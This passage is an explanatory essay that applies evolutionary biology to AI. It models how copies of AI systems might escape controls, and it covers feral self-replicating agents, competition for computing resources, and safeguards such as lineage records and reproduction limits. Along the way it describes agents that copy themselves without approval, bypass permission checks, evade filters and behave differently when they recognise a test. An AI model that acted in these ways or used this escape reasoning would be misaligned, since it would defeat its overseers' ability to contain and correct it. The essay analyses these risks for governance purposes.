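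In *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, Gross, Yelin and colleagues (2024) found that larger populations of *E. coli* evolved greater resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin. They grew the bacteria in rising concentrations of the drug. Resistance stalled at about ten times its original level in cultures of 0.6 millilitres or less, but reached about 250 times the original level in cultures of 8 millilitres. On a large plate, which held even more bacteria, it rose more than 400-fold within nine days. High resistance required a combination of rare mutations, which a small population was unlikely to produce.

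The formula so far counts only new escape variants. If ten of the 10,000 copies can already evade the control, the expected number of successful escapes rises by 10 × 0.2 = 2, to 2.4, and the chance of escape rises from 33% to 91%. Orr and Unckless show that existing variants matter more than new ones when their share of the population exceeds u/d, which here is two in 10,000. When AI systems already come in many varieties, defenders therefore need to know first which ones the control would miss today.

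Tanaka and Wahl found that very small populations can survive control more often than medium-sized ones if the escape trait is slightly harmful before the control begins. Random drift sometimes makes such a trait common in a small population, while selection keeps it rare in a larger one. A few hundred AI copies descended from one model are similar to the small population, because nearly all of them have the trait or nearly all lack it.

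### Where AI breaks the assumptions

Orr and Unckless assume that conditions change once and then stay the same, that no newcomers arrive, and that each copy of the escape trait succeeds or fails independently. They also assume a constant mutation rate, unaffected by what the population needs. All of these assumptions could fail for AI.

The last of these matters most. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive, then find code that provides them. An agent that knew why other copies had disappeared could try a few likely remedies instead of relying on random mutations. If this raised u from one in 10,000 to one in 100, then 100 copies would have the same 33% chance of escape as 10,000 that mutated at random. An agent could also send a successful method to unrelated copies, which would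 save lineages that were about to die out.

Exact copies of a model are likely to succeed or fail together, which can lower the chance that any of them escapes. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model can get around a certain control, and that if it can, every copy will. The chance of an escape is then 1 in 10,000, whether there are 100 copies or 10,000. But if the model can get around the control, it fails for every copy at once.

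The control may also fail to reach some copies, so the total may never fall to zero. Wheatley and colleagues suspect that some of their patient's bacteria survived the meropenem behind physical barriers such as biofilms, the layers of slime in which bacteria often live. A model on an unplugged hard drive is even better protected, and someone could restart it years later.

Defenders can also change their methods, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same throughout treatment. If they update a filter soon after the first escape variant appears, they can remove the variant while it is still rare, which lowers p. Nobody has measured u or p for AI systems in the wild, so the formula is more useful for comparing controls than for predicting whether one will fail.

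### Repeated introductions

A virus from animals may fail to spread among people many times before it succeeds. Epidemiologists measure how well it spreads by the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is below 1, every outbreak eventually dies out, after an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, or five cases when R = 0.8.

Each case still gives the virus a chance to adapt, as Rustom Antia and colleagues showed in a 2003 analysis of how new diseases emerge. Suppose each case has a one in 5,000 chance of producing a strain that has R above 1 and takes hold. One introduction, which leads to five cases on average, then carries a risk of 5/5,000, or 0.1%, but 1,000 introductions carry a risk of 63%. The calculation is the same as for evolutionary rescue, with N = 1 and d = 0.2. If R were 0.95, an average outbreak would have 20 cases, and the risk from 1,000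 introductions would be 98%.

An AI agent that breaks out of a test, makes a few copies of itself and is gone by the next morning resembles one of these failed outbreaks. It may do no damage, but the long-run risk depends on how many such incidents happen and how many copies each produces. The risk per incident will probably change. Later models may be more capable and may have been trained on accounts of earlier attempts, while defenders will have closed some of the gaps those attempts revealed.

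Deleting escaped copies does not prevent new ones from appearing if the source remains. *Gut to lung translocation and antibiotic mediated selection shape the dynamics* describes another intensive-care patient, in whom resistance to meropenem evolved twice and *Pseudomonas* colonised the lungs a second time. The gut can be a reservoir from which bacteria return to the lungs. For AI, the reservoir would be the laboratories, companies and criminals that still had the original system.

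### The "Wuhan moment"

The dispute over a "Wuhan moment" is partly about whether such introductions can be prevented. Müller and colleagues claim that "all conceivable routes" for new diseases were known before COVID-19 and could have been restricted.

Boudry doubts both claims. He thinks nobody could have mapped every route before 2020, let alone the mutations that made the virus so successful, and says many epidemiologists expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. He writes that banning markets that sell exotic animals would have been sensible but would only have lowered the risk. He expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems might cause trouble.

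Regulators can restrict a route without knowing which mutation will arrive by it, although "all conceivable routes" is too strong. The World Health Organization's 2018 list of priority diseases already included SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses that came from animals. Lowering the risk is also worthwhile in itself. In the example above, reducing introductions from 1,000 to 500 would cut the risk from 63% to 39%.

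Boudry's original objection is stronger. He argues that AI lacks the virus's long history of evolution in the wild, which the virus would have had even if it had leaked from a laboratory. But people can design an AI system to spread, or train it in the skills it would need to spread, so the lack of such a history protects us less than it would with a virus.

### Competition for resources

An AI population that escaped control could do great harm, though it would not necessarily do so. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expect harm mainly because AI systems and people share resources, so an AI system that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive, most clearly energy and computing power.

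If 1,000 copies of an AI system doubled every week, there would be more than a billion after 20 weeks. Suitable computers would run out well before that, after which a lineage could grow only by taking them from people or other AI systems. The lineages that took the most would tend to leave the most descendants, even if none of them had a hostile aim.

But other limits usually stop a population before it has used up everything. Rats eat the same grain as people, yet cats, traps and disease keep them from eating all of it. A feral AI system would use machines that somebody owns, pays for and can switch off. Losing computing power would also be less serious than losing food. It could close banks and disrupt hospitals, which would be a disaster, but it would leave farms and wells intact. To threaten human survival directly by taking resources, AI systems would probably have to control power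 stations, factories or land and run them without people's help.

Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* describes how competition could harm people even if no AI system escaped. It imagines two countries run by AI, in which people no longer contribute to the economy. The first devotes itself to its people's pleasure, while the second spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. If the first grew by 3% a year and the second by 5%, the second's size relative to the first would increase about sevenfold in a century. The second might then conquer the first and eventually get rid of its own people.

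This scenario assumes that AI already governs and that people have nothing to offer. A larger country also does not always conquer a smaller one, which may have allies or good defences. But the scenario does differ from pest control, because here people lose out by being an expense.

### Harm without intelligence

Müller and colleagues cite the rabies virus as a manipulator without intelligence. It has only five genes, yet it can make an infected animal aggressive while the animal's saliva fills with virus, so that its bites infect others. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that robots that evolved only the intelligence of animals could do significant harm, especially if they cooperated in large numbers as ants and wasps do.

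The rabies example shows that a manipulator can be simple, but it is little help in estimating how large the harm would be. Rabies became good at manipulating mammals over a long period of evolution, and it hardly ever passes between people. Language models have a head start in manipulating people because they have learned from human writing what persuades them.

### Computer worms and their defenders

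Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing analogue to feral AI. Some change their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have kept up for decades, and there has been no true catastrophe. He expects a similar arms race with feral AI, in which neither side wins permanently. In his view, human survival would be at risk only if a rogue system improved so fast that nobody had time to respond.

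Worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves, have sometimes spread faster at first than people could stop them. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected about 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. It disrupted cash machines and flights before administrators blocked it. In 2017, a worm called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. A researcher stopped most of its spread by registering a web address that worked as an off switch.

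Each of these worms used a fixed method of attack and could not rewrite itself to use another. Their history is therefore good evidence about programs that spread without evolving much, but weaker evidence about agents that can look for new weaknesses. However, the size of AI models helps defenders. Slammer was 376 bytes long, while a model with 14 billion weights is about 75 million times as large and needs powerful hardware. Far fewer computers can run such a model, and their owners are more likely to notice it.

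Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Suppose defenders updated their tools once a week and feral agents produced a new generation every four hours, the illustrative interval used earlier for agents that rewrite their own code. The agents would go through 42 generations between updates. A variant with a 50% advantage takes 23 generations to grow from 1% to 99% of a population, so each update could arrive after another variant had replaced the one it was designed for. Such fast turnover would make the feral population hard to eradicate, but would not by itself make it large.

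Defenders can adapt faster than humans evolve. A person's immune system can respond to fast-changing bacteria within days, although human generations last decades, and Boudry expects obedient AI systems to protect people in a similar way by hunting down feral ones. This would work less well if both were built on the same model, because the obedient system might share the weaknesses that had let the feral one escape.

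### When parasites destroy their hosts

Boudry also points out that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that viruses often become less lethal over time. Biologists often explain this with the trade-off theory of virulence, which Roy Anderson and Robert May developed around 1980. A parasite that exploits its host more heavily may spread faster, but it stops spreading sooner if the host dies.

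Let a be the daily rate at which an infection kills its hosts and m the daily rate at which they recover, so that an infection lasts 1/(a + m) days on average. If daily spread rises with the square root of a, then in suitable units

R = √a/(a + m)

With m = 0.1, a mild strain with a = 0.01 has an R of 0.91, and a strain with a = 0.1 has an R of 1.58. At a = 1, hosts die so quickly that R falls back to 0.91. Selection therefore favours the middle strain, which kills half the hosts it infects because a and m are equal.

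Something similar happened with rabbits in Australia. Scientists released the myxoma virus there in 1950 to control them, and at first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Less deadly strains became the most common within a few years, but they typically still killed 70–95%.

The theory predicts restraint only if harming the host reduces the parasite's spread. Feral AI would live on computers, so selection might favour variants that left the hardware undamaged and attracted little attention. Variants that defrauded or misled people could spread equally well. At present, people generate the electricity and repair the machines, so an AI population that ruined society would probably ruin itself too. However, later consequences do not affect which variants selection favours now. In one of Hintze's experiments, a mutant took 99 of the 100 parent places and then left no working offspring.

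The known extinctions also tend to involve attackers that are new to their victims and can survive without them. The amphibian trade has helped spread the chytrid fungus around the world, where it has contributed to the decline of hundreds of amphibian species and has probably wiped out dozens. After the fungus kills off one species, it can persist in others that tolerate it. The brown tree snake reached Guam in the mid-twentieth century and eliminated most of the island's native forest birds, living on lizards and other prey as the birds became rare. Feral AI would be new to people, and it would not depend on any particular group of victims.

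But most species lost in this way lived in small areas, such as a single island or a few mountain streams. Billions of people live across every continent except Antarctica. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population without coming close to wiping out humanity. Biology therefore provides better evidence against human extinction than against the "possible collapse of human society" that Müller and colleagues also fear.

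Boudry acknowledges an important exception to his rule, since early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. He attributes these extinctions to humans' superior intelligence and technology, but argues that feral AI would have to compete with benign AI systems as well as with people. This is reassuring only if the benign systems are roughly as capable as the feral ones and remain under human control.

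## Whether AI would be a new major transition in evolution

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe the threat as a new major transition in evolution. Szathmáry warns of a transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The term "major transition" comes from a theory he and the biologist John Maynard Smith published in 1995. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has used the theory to describe a different possibility, in which people and AI become parts of a single evolving individual.

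### What counts as a major transition

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in the history of life. They defined these transitions mainly as changes in how "information is stored and transmitted", as *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains. They also noted that after a transition, things that could once reproduce on their own can often do so only as parts of a larger whole.

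One example is the eukaryotic cell, the kind that makes up animals, plants and fungi. It arose more than 1.5 billion years ago, when a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, another single-celled organism. The bacterium's descendants are now mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy. They have lost nearly all their genes (human mitochondria have 37) and cannot live alone. When the cell divides, each daughter cell receives some of them.

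Multicellular bodies are another example. Their ancestors were single cells that stayed together after dividing. Most cells in a human body leave no descendants after the body dies, because only eggs and sperm can found a new one. A skin cell's genes still reach the next generation, because all the body's cells come from one fertilised egg and are nearly identical genetically. The biologist David Queller called transitions that unite relatives, like this one, fraternal, and those that unite unrelated partners, such as the archaeon and the bacterium, egalitarian.

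Other items on the list created no new individual. Language let people pass on what they had learned without waiting for genes to change, but people still reproduce as separate organisms. Critics objected that the list mixed new kinds of individual with new forms of inheritance, and later work has concentrated on new individuals. But there was a reason to include both, because a change in how inheritance works can alter what all later lineages can evolve, as *Transitions in cognitive evolution* points out.

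For a whole to count as a new individual, its parts have to reproduce together. Wholes also have to differ in ways that their offspring inherit and that affect how many offspring they leave. These are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, applied to wholes instead of their parts. Finally, something has to limit conflict between the parts, and *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* includes this in its definition of an individual. Otherwise, parts can multiply at the expense of the whole they depend on, as cancer cells do in a body.

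### AI as a separate population

Szathmáry warns that AI systems could form a population of their own, with people as their competitors or subjects. People and AI would not form a larger individual in this scenario, so it would not be a transition like the one that produced the eukaryotic cell.

AI could still be a transition in how information passes between generations. AI systems can pass on acquired changes, borrow from unrelated lineages and be copied exactly. Bacteria and human cultures can do the first two, but no living lineage combines them with exact copying. Language is the closest precedent, and Szathmáry kept it on his later list of seven transitions.

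New individuals could also form within the AI population. An agent's weights, prompt, tools and memory can now spread separately. If they came to spread only as a set, this would resemble the origin of chromosomes, when genes that had replicated separately became linked and replicated together. The agents that Pan and colleagues built came close, since each copied itself as a single folder. But anyone can still move a prompt from one agent to another, and a prompt that spreads well by itself may not benefit the agents that run it. An agent is a weak candidate for an individual as long as its parts can easily spread separately.

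Even if evolving AI were a major transition, it would not necessarily replace people. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that simpler and more complex forms of life usually coexist after a transition. Bacteria and archaea are still everywhere, including inside us. Language is a less comforting precedent, because humans went on to exterminate many large animals after acquiring it. Whether AI would do the same to us depends on competition for resources and on who controls AI's reproduction, and we cannot predict either from the theory of major transitions.

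### A child, a parent and a device

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, first asks whether human societies could become individuals, as beehives have. He thinks this is almost impossible. A hive produces new hives that resemble it because its bees descend from one queen, but human societies do not reproduce in this way. To change that, a government would have to assign people to groups, forbid them to have children outside their group and split the successful groups in two. People would have strong reasons to break such rules.

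He thinks a person and an AI device are much easier to join, because people already reproduce and a device's contents are easy to copy. His argument relies on what he calls ecological scaffolding, in which outside conditions can make a group reproduce as a unit before its members have evolved a way to do so.

Rainey illustrates this with an experiment on two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in whether they glowed green or red. The experimenters put an equal mix of the two into each of 60 wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the other 30. The faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds when they chose at random, but both strains survived when they chose the wells closest to an even mix.

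Selection among wells therefore overcame selection among cells. However, the experimenters did all the work of reproducing the wells, and the wells passed on their colour only roughly, since a sample of 100 cells from an even mix is typically off by about five percentage points. Rainey expects that bacteria kept under these rules for longer would evolve ways to stay in balance on their own. The support for this comes from mathematical models, in which the balance persists even after the outside rules end.

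For people, the scaffold would be a law requiring everyone to own an AI device and parents to copy its contents onto a device for each child. After years of learning from one person, a device would differ from everyone else's. Phones already influence whom people meet and how they look after their health, so some of these differences could affect how many children people have. A person and a device that did well together would pass on a version of both to the person's children, and selection would act on the pair. It would favour pairs in which the person and the AI relied more on each other, until people could hardly manage without the AI and parents passed it on without any law.

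Rainey leaves open whether the AI should come from one parent or both, but he suspects that one would work better. Mitochondria normally come only from the mother. If both parents contributed them, different mitochondria would compete inside the child, and harmful ones could spread. But if children received only their mother's AI, a son's copy would not be passed on, so selection would not remove an AI trait that harmed only men's chances of having children.

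One objection is that people have always inherited useful tools, such as hammers, without becoming one organism with them. Rainey replies that AI, unlike a hammer, can learn from its user and respond immediately. This is a good reason to expect people and AI to adapt to each other faster, but the resemblance between a parent's AI and a child's matters just as much.

That resemblance could easily disappear. If a company's updates removed 10% of the difference between a family's AI and the average one each year, only about 4% (0.9^30) would remain after 30 years for the next generation to inherit. If all devices ended up running the same model with the same settings, the human-AI pairs would differ only in their humans.

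Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable", which is plausible for the law but not for its evolutionary effects. Suppose children receive their mother's AI, and women who use one version have 2.2 children on average while the others have 2. With this 10% advantage, that version would take 96 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population, or about 2,900 years at 30 years per generation. But a government or company could change every device in an afternoon, and Rainey worries that states or religious groups would use the copying to spread their own aims. If they did, they would be breeding the pairs, and the direction of change would depend on them.

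### A part that comes from within

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg describe a larger and vaguer union. They argue that growing dependence could turn people and AI into one individual that selection acts on as a whole. They imagine a single AI, spread across the world's institutions, that would persist without copying itself. People would provide reproduction and energy, and the AI would coordinate their behaviour and memory, much as the nucleus regulates a cell that mitochondria power.

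The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists signs that Rainey and Hochberg see. AI already influences whom people date, which careers they enter and what education they get, and people increasingly rely on it to remember and decide things. These are signs of influence and dependence, which are not the same as joint reproduction. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* makes this point about whole societies, whose members may be unable to live apart even though the society does not reproduce in the Darwinian sense. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, also separates evolution from thinking, so a person and an AI could in principle think as one system without reproducing as one.

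Rainey and Hochberg acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with the eukaryotic cell. The archaeon and the bacterium had both been reproducing independently before they joined, whereas people made AI. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) develops a separate proposal from this difference. A lineage can itself produce a new component, and if offspring reliably inherit that component, the combination may become a new individual. He calls this an autogenic transition.

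Rainey's clearest biological example of something new arising within a lineage is a facial cancer that spreads between Tasmanian devils. Its cells descend from the body of a single devil, but they now form their own lineage, which mutates and evolves as a parasite. This is close to what Müller and colleagues fear from AI. Rainey argues that such a lineage could instead become part of its host's reproduction, and he cites experiments in which mutant bacteria that exploited simple groups came to act as the seeds of new groups.

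He then sets out three routes by which people and AI might combine:

| Route | What the AI does | Does the combination reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Influences people for generations but leaves no offspring | No |
| Replicating AI | Evolves in lineages of its own, which then become people's partners | Only if the partners come to reproduce together |
| Inherited AI | Passes from parents to children under a stable rule | Yes |

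The first route is essentially the global AI of the 2025 paper, which Rainey now places largely outside Darwinian individuality. A single worldwide system would also have no rivals of its own kind, so selection would have no variation between systems to act on. The route through inherited AI is the strongest candidate, but it depends on families' devices staying different from one another. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey does not predict such a transition but describes the conditions under which people could recognise one.

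Inherited AI would also have to be passed on only within families. Suppose one version lowers the average number of children its users have from 2 to 1.8, but each user also gives a copy to one friend. That version leaves 2.8 copies for every 2 its rivals leave, so it spreads even though its users have fewer children. Mitochondria rarely spread this way because they cannot move to an unrelated person's cells. Software can be copied to anyone, and a law requiring parents to pass their AI to their children would not by itself prevent other sharing. Of the conditions for a new individual, controlling conflict would probably be the hardest to meet.

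### How shared fate could cost people their autonomy

If the AI could spread only through its users' children, the AI and its users would share an interest in the users staying alive and fertile. An AI that drove people to suicide or left them too poor to have a family would leave fewer copies.

But the interests of the AI and its users would align only on the number of descendants. If people who stay at home have three children instead of two, an AI that discourages its users from studying or moving away would spread, along with any inherited tendency to obey it, even if most of its users would have preferred another life. The cells in a body are a more extreme case. Their interests match the body's almost perfectly, and they have no freedom. A damaged cell often kills itself, which benefits the body and therefore the cell's own genes in other cells.

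Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier transitions also reduced autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of life. But it was the larger wholes that became more complex and stable, which is little evidence of whether the change would be good for people, who would be the parts. People can suffer from losing control of their lives in a way that a mitochondrion presumably cannot.

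By 2026 Rainey sounds more worried. He points out that the partner that starts a transition does not necessarily end up controlling it. Selection on the combination of people and AI would favour whichever part coordinated it best, and people would gain no advantage from having invented AI. They could end up in "an essential but subordinate role", as mitochondria did.

He also suggests that businesses could go through such a transition first. Companies compete, but they rarely produce new companies that resemble them. If an AI system held a company's routines, training and decisions, someone could copy it into a new setting and hire staff to work with it. Markets would favour the business-AI combinations that left the most offspring, and these would tend to keep the employees who did what the AI told them.

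Selection among companies could act much faster than any process that depends on human births. With one new generation of companies a year, a trait that gave companies a 10% advantage would spread from 1% to 99% of them in about a century. People would also have less protection, because a company can hire replacements from outside and doesn't depend on its employees having children. Employees could lose their autonomy without the shared reproductive fate that is supposed to align their interests with the company's.

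## Controlling copying and inheritance

Evolution stops if nothing reproduces, or if offspring inherit none of the differences between their parents. Müller and colleagues address these conditions in their first two recommendations. They want people to keep centralised control over how AI systems reproduce, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control must be "absolute and complete". They also want to "treat model variants as genetic material", according to their abstract in The Living Library.

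The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes ways to control copying and inheritance. A system would need a person's approval to deploy itself or move to a new host. Developers would record where each adapter or merged model came from, and someone would review it. The researchers also call for licences, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system.

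Prevention matters because eradication rarely works. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Boudry, Quillette, 2026) describes smallpox as the only infectious disease people have eradicated after centuries of trying, although rinderpest, a cattle disease, has also been eradicated. No control is absolute in practice, but even incomplete limits on copying reduce the chance of escape, because that chance rises with the number of copies.

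### Five properties of an ordinary coding agent

Rana and Singh support the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, but argue that regulators cannot enforce it without measurable thresholds. Current frameworks, such as the EU's AI Act, mostly cover a system's intended use, capability, transparency and security. Assessors cannot tell from this information when one system has become a population of variants that persist and compete. Rana and Singh therefore want them to check for five properties.

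Suppose a company has a coding agent that repairs software overnight. The agent keeps notes on what worked and has a cloud account for starting test servers.

| Property | How the coding agent has it |
|---|---|
| Creating new instances | It can start a server and run a second copy of itself there |
| Inheritance | The copy reads the same notes and uses the same tools |
| Variation | Each copy rewrites its notes and writes new tools as it works |
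| Selection | Each morning, a script keeps the copy that repaired the most faults and deletes the others |
| Access to its environment | It can use a command line, a web browser and the cloud account |

The agent has all five properties, although nobody set out to build an evolving system. Rana and Singh do not say how much of each property should trigger controls, and a yes-or-no checklist would flag many useful agents. Whether the cycle can run without people seems more important. It could continue unattended for months if the script also starts the next night's copies from the winner, but not if an engineer has to start each copy.

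Rana and Singh's release thresholds would break the cycle mainly at the first step. The agent could not acquire cloud servers by itself or deploy itself unsupervised. It would run in an isolated environment, and a separate system would log its riskiest actions. The developer would also have to specify shutdown tests in advance and show that the agent still accepts correction under unfamiliar conditions.

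Each variant would carry a digital signature, a code that the company computes from the agent's files with a secret key. A server can check the signature before running the agent, and the check fails if any character in the files has changed. If a variant proved dangerous, the company could revoke its signature, and servers that check signatures would refuse to run it.

These thresholds each forbid something or require a safeguard, so they do not quite provide the measurement that Rana and Singh ask for. Assessors could borrow the reproduction number from epidemiology. If 200 instances in a test started 30 others without approval, the average would be 0.15 unapproved offspring per instance, and a regulator could set a limit far below 1. Developers would have to keep counting unapproved offspring after release, because an agent may behave differently then.

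### Tracing a fault through its descendants

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, deployment settings and reward models, which score a model's answers during training. If the coding agent's notes contained a trick for getting around permission checks, the company could use the records to find which copies had read those notes and which models it had later trained on those copies' work.

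Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, propose testing for such faults at four levels: states, updates, trajectories and lineages. For the coding agent, a state test would measure how often the current version bypasses permissions. An update test would compare the versions before and after a change under identical conditions.

Small increases can add up, so Gong and colleagues would also follow the agent's trajectory over many updates. Suppose each update raises the rate of bypassed permissions by 0.3 percentage points, and the company investigates only increases above 0.5 points. It would never investigate, but a rate that began at 0.2% would reach 6.2% after 20 updates. Finally, Gong and colleagues would test the agent's lineage for the fault, checking its successors and anything else derived from it.

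The framework also separates the risk in proposed changes from the risk that selection adds. If q is each candidate's share of the proposals, p its share after selection and r its measured risk, selection changes the average risk by

Σpr − Σqr

Gong and colleagues give the example of two equally weighted proposals that lead to harmful actions 10% and 30% of the time, an average of 20%. If the evaluator always chooses the second, selection raises the rate by ten percentage points. This increase is the selection term of the Price equation, with risk as the trait. To calculate it, developers have to keep and test the rejected candidates as well as the accepted ones.

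Records of descent can suggest where a fault came from but can't prove it. Two related agents may both bypass permissions because they read the same bad advice online. Gong and colleagues suggest removing the suspected source, keeping everything the system has learned since, and testing whether the fault remains. Testing the descendants would then help show whether they inherited the fault.

Gong and colleagues also propose controls on who may change what. The coding agent could suggest a new skill but could not edit its own security tests. Developers would try the skill in an isolated copy first, and whoever proposed it could not approve it. Changes to the approval process would need approval from an authority that those changes could not replace. They present all this as a framework and report no experiment testing how well it works.

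### Separating learning from inheritance

Developers could give AI agents something like the separation between an animal's reproductive cells, or germline, and the rest of its body. A company would keep a reference version of the agent that did no work. Deployed copies would start from that version and learn as they worked, but nothing they learned would reach the reference version, or any later copy, without review.

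This would make review practical. Suppose 10,000 deployed copies each save five changes a day. At five minutes per change, reading all 50,000 would take about 520 people working eight hours a day. If the company instead considered only the 100 most promising changes each week for its next reference version, one person could read them in just over one working day. Improvement would be slower, because a useful discovery would have to wait for the next version.

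The barrier would be easier to bypass than an animal's. Deployed agents can share what they have learned without going through the reference version, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board in July 2026. A company might also train its next model on records of the agents' work, which could pass on traits that a reviewer who had read only the proposed changes would miss.

A germline also does not stop evolution inside the body. Cancer cells mutate and compete there, but their lineage normally dies with the patient. The facial cancer of Tasmanian devils is an exception because it spreads from one animal to another. An agent that ran for years and kept creating helpers could likewise produce an evolving population without altering the reference version. Deployed copies would therefore need a limited lifespan, and the company would have to delete their memories and helpers when it shut them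 down.

Inspecting new variants before they reproduce would also help. *Robot Evolution* notes that an evolved robot first exists as a digital specification, which people could test and destroy before building anything. Reviewers of AI agents can similarly read a new prompt or tool. They cannot read a model's weights this way, so to check changes to the weights they would have to run the model in isolation and rely heavily on its behaviour.

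### Microbes that depend on people

Biologists have spent decades building organisms designed not to survive outside the laboratory. In 1977, Curtiss and colleagues developed a strain of *E. coli* that could grow only if people supplied substances it could not make itself, according to *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA*. Some newer strains need a synthetic amino acid not found in nature.

Researchers measure how well this works by the escape frequency, the chance that a cell gets around the containment. The US National Institutes of Health recommends a rate below one in 100 million, according to *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch*. Some strains escape far more often. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* reports one escape mutant per 71,000 cell divisions in a strain that needs a synthetic amino acid to protect itself from its own poison.

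*A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* tested 18 strains that depend on theophylline, a drug related to caffeine. Their escape frequencies ranged from about one in 560,000 to one in 34,000, though most were at the test's detection limit and may be lower. Rovner and colleagues did better by making three essential genes depend on a synthetic amino acid. *Genetic Code Expansion* reports that escapes from their strain were too rare to detect.

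Some bacteria can escape even when a safeguard meets the official standard of one in 100 million. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so 10,000 would survive at that rate. Engineers can lower the rate by combining safeguards. If failures are independent, two safeguards that each fail once in 100,000 cells would both fail once in ten billion. But *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments* warns that neighbouring organisms or the environment may supply a missing nutrient, which could defeat every safeguard that relies on its absence.

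An AI agent built on a closed model resembles these microbes, because its instructions and code do nothing without access to the model. A stolen password would restore that access, and an open-weight model might replace the closed one, much as a neighbour can feed a dependent bacterium. A developer could add another dependency by encrypting the weights and supplying a fresh key every hour. But anyone who obtains the decrypted weights even once can make copies that never need a key, whereas a bacterium that finds some of its missing nutrient soon runs out again.

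The escape frequency of AI agents is also much harder to measure. Microbiologists can test billions of cells cheaply. If an AI agent fails to escape in 300 independent trials, a developer can be 95% confident only that its escape rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million trials, and the result would still be misleading if the agent behaved differently when it recognised a test. Developers could more easily follow microbiologists in publishing measured failure rates and combining barriers that fail for different reasons.

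### Reproduction centres

*Robot Evolution* proposes that evolving robots reproduce only in one or a few centres, where machines print and assemble them. Operators could count the robots, limit daily production, test each new robot before release and stop evolution by shutting down the centres. In case robots learned to reproduce elsewhere, people could also control the supply of an ingredient every robot needs.

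Robots might still evolve ways around these controls. Some might stop sharing their data, so the proposal includes a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box. Others might evolve large eyes or endearing sounds that make people reluctant to switch them off. Users' protests over the withdrawal of GPT-4o suggest that people can become similarly attached to software that has no body.

The nearest thing to a reproduction centre for large AI models is a data centre full of GPUs. Cloud companies could refuse to run unsigned models and limit the number of copies a customer starts. This would work less well for models small enough to run on a personal computer.

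### Existing rules on self-replication

In March 2024, a meeting of AI scientists in Beijing produced a statement of "red lines", signed by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, among others. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The statement had no legal force. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues announced that two systems had crossed this line, although that depends on whether the researchers' instruction to replicate counts as approval.

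The EU's AI Act mentions self-replication in its preamble as a possible risk of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, lists self-replication among the capabilities developers should consider when assessing risks. Developers can follow the code to show they comply with the Act, but the code does not prohibit self-replication. A Chinese governance framework from 2024 also names self-replication as a risk without banning it.

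In the United States, no federal law requires developers to evaluate a model's risks before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal that the campaign group published in December 2026. Members of Congress have put forward several bills:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to stop a model that had escaped control, according to 24.KG's *Как обуздать «бунт» ИИ?*
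- Representative Ro Khanna plans a temporary ban on AI that improves itself and changes its objectives without human input. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* adds that developers who disabled logging or containment could face criminal penalties.
- The Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligent AI and pause AI development until safety rules exist, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

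These bills may not pass. Common Dreams reported in September that House Speaker Mike Johnson hoped any safeguards would be voluntary. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have the traits the Sanders bill would ban.

Laws aimed at superintelligence could also miss a fairly simple agent that spreads well. A British bill that the MP Alex Sobel introduced in September might cover some of these agents, because it defines superintelligence by the ability to get round or disable human authorities in ways that damage national security. A population of simple agents might have that ability even if no single agent did. But a rule against releasing agents that can copy themselves without approval would be easier to enforce, because a regulator could apply it before anyone knew how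 much damage the agents might do.

AI companies have treated replication inconsistently. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required stricter security if a model showed early signs of autonomous replication, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set a threshold for models that could rent hardware and run more copies of themselves. Both companies later replaced these thresholds with others, mostly about AI research and deception. In April 2025, OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a list of risks that it studies but does not formally track.

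### Public weights, records and power

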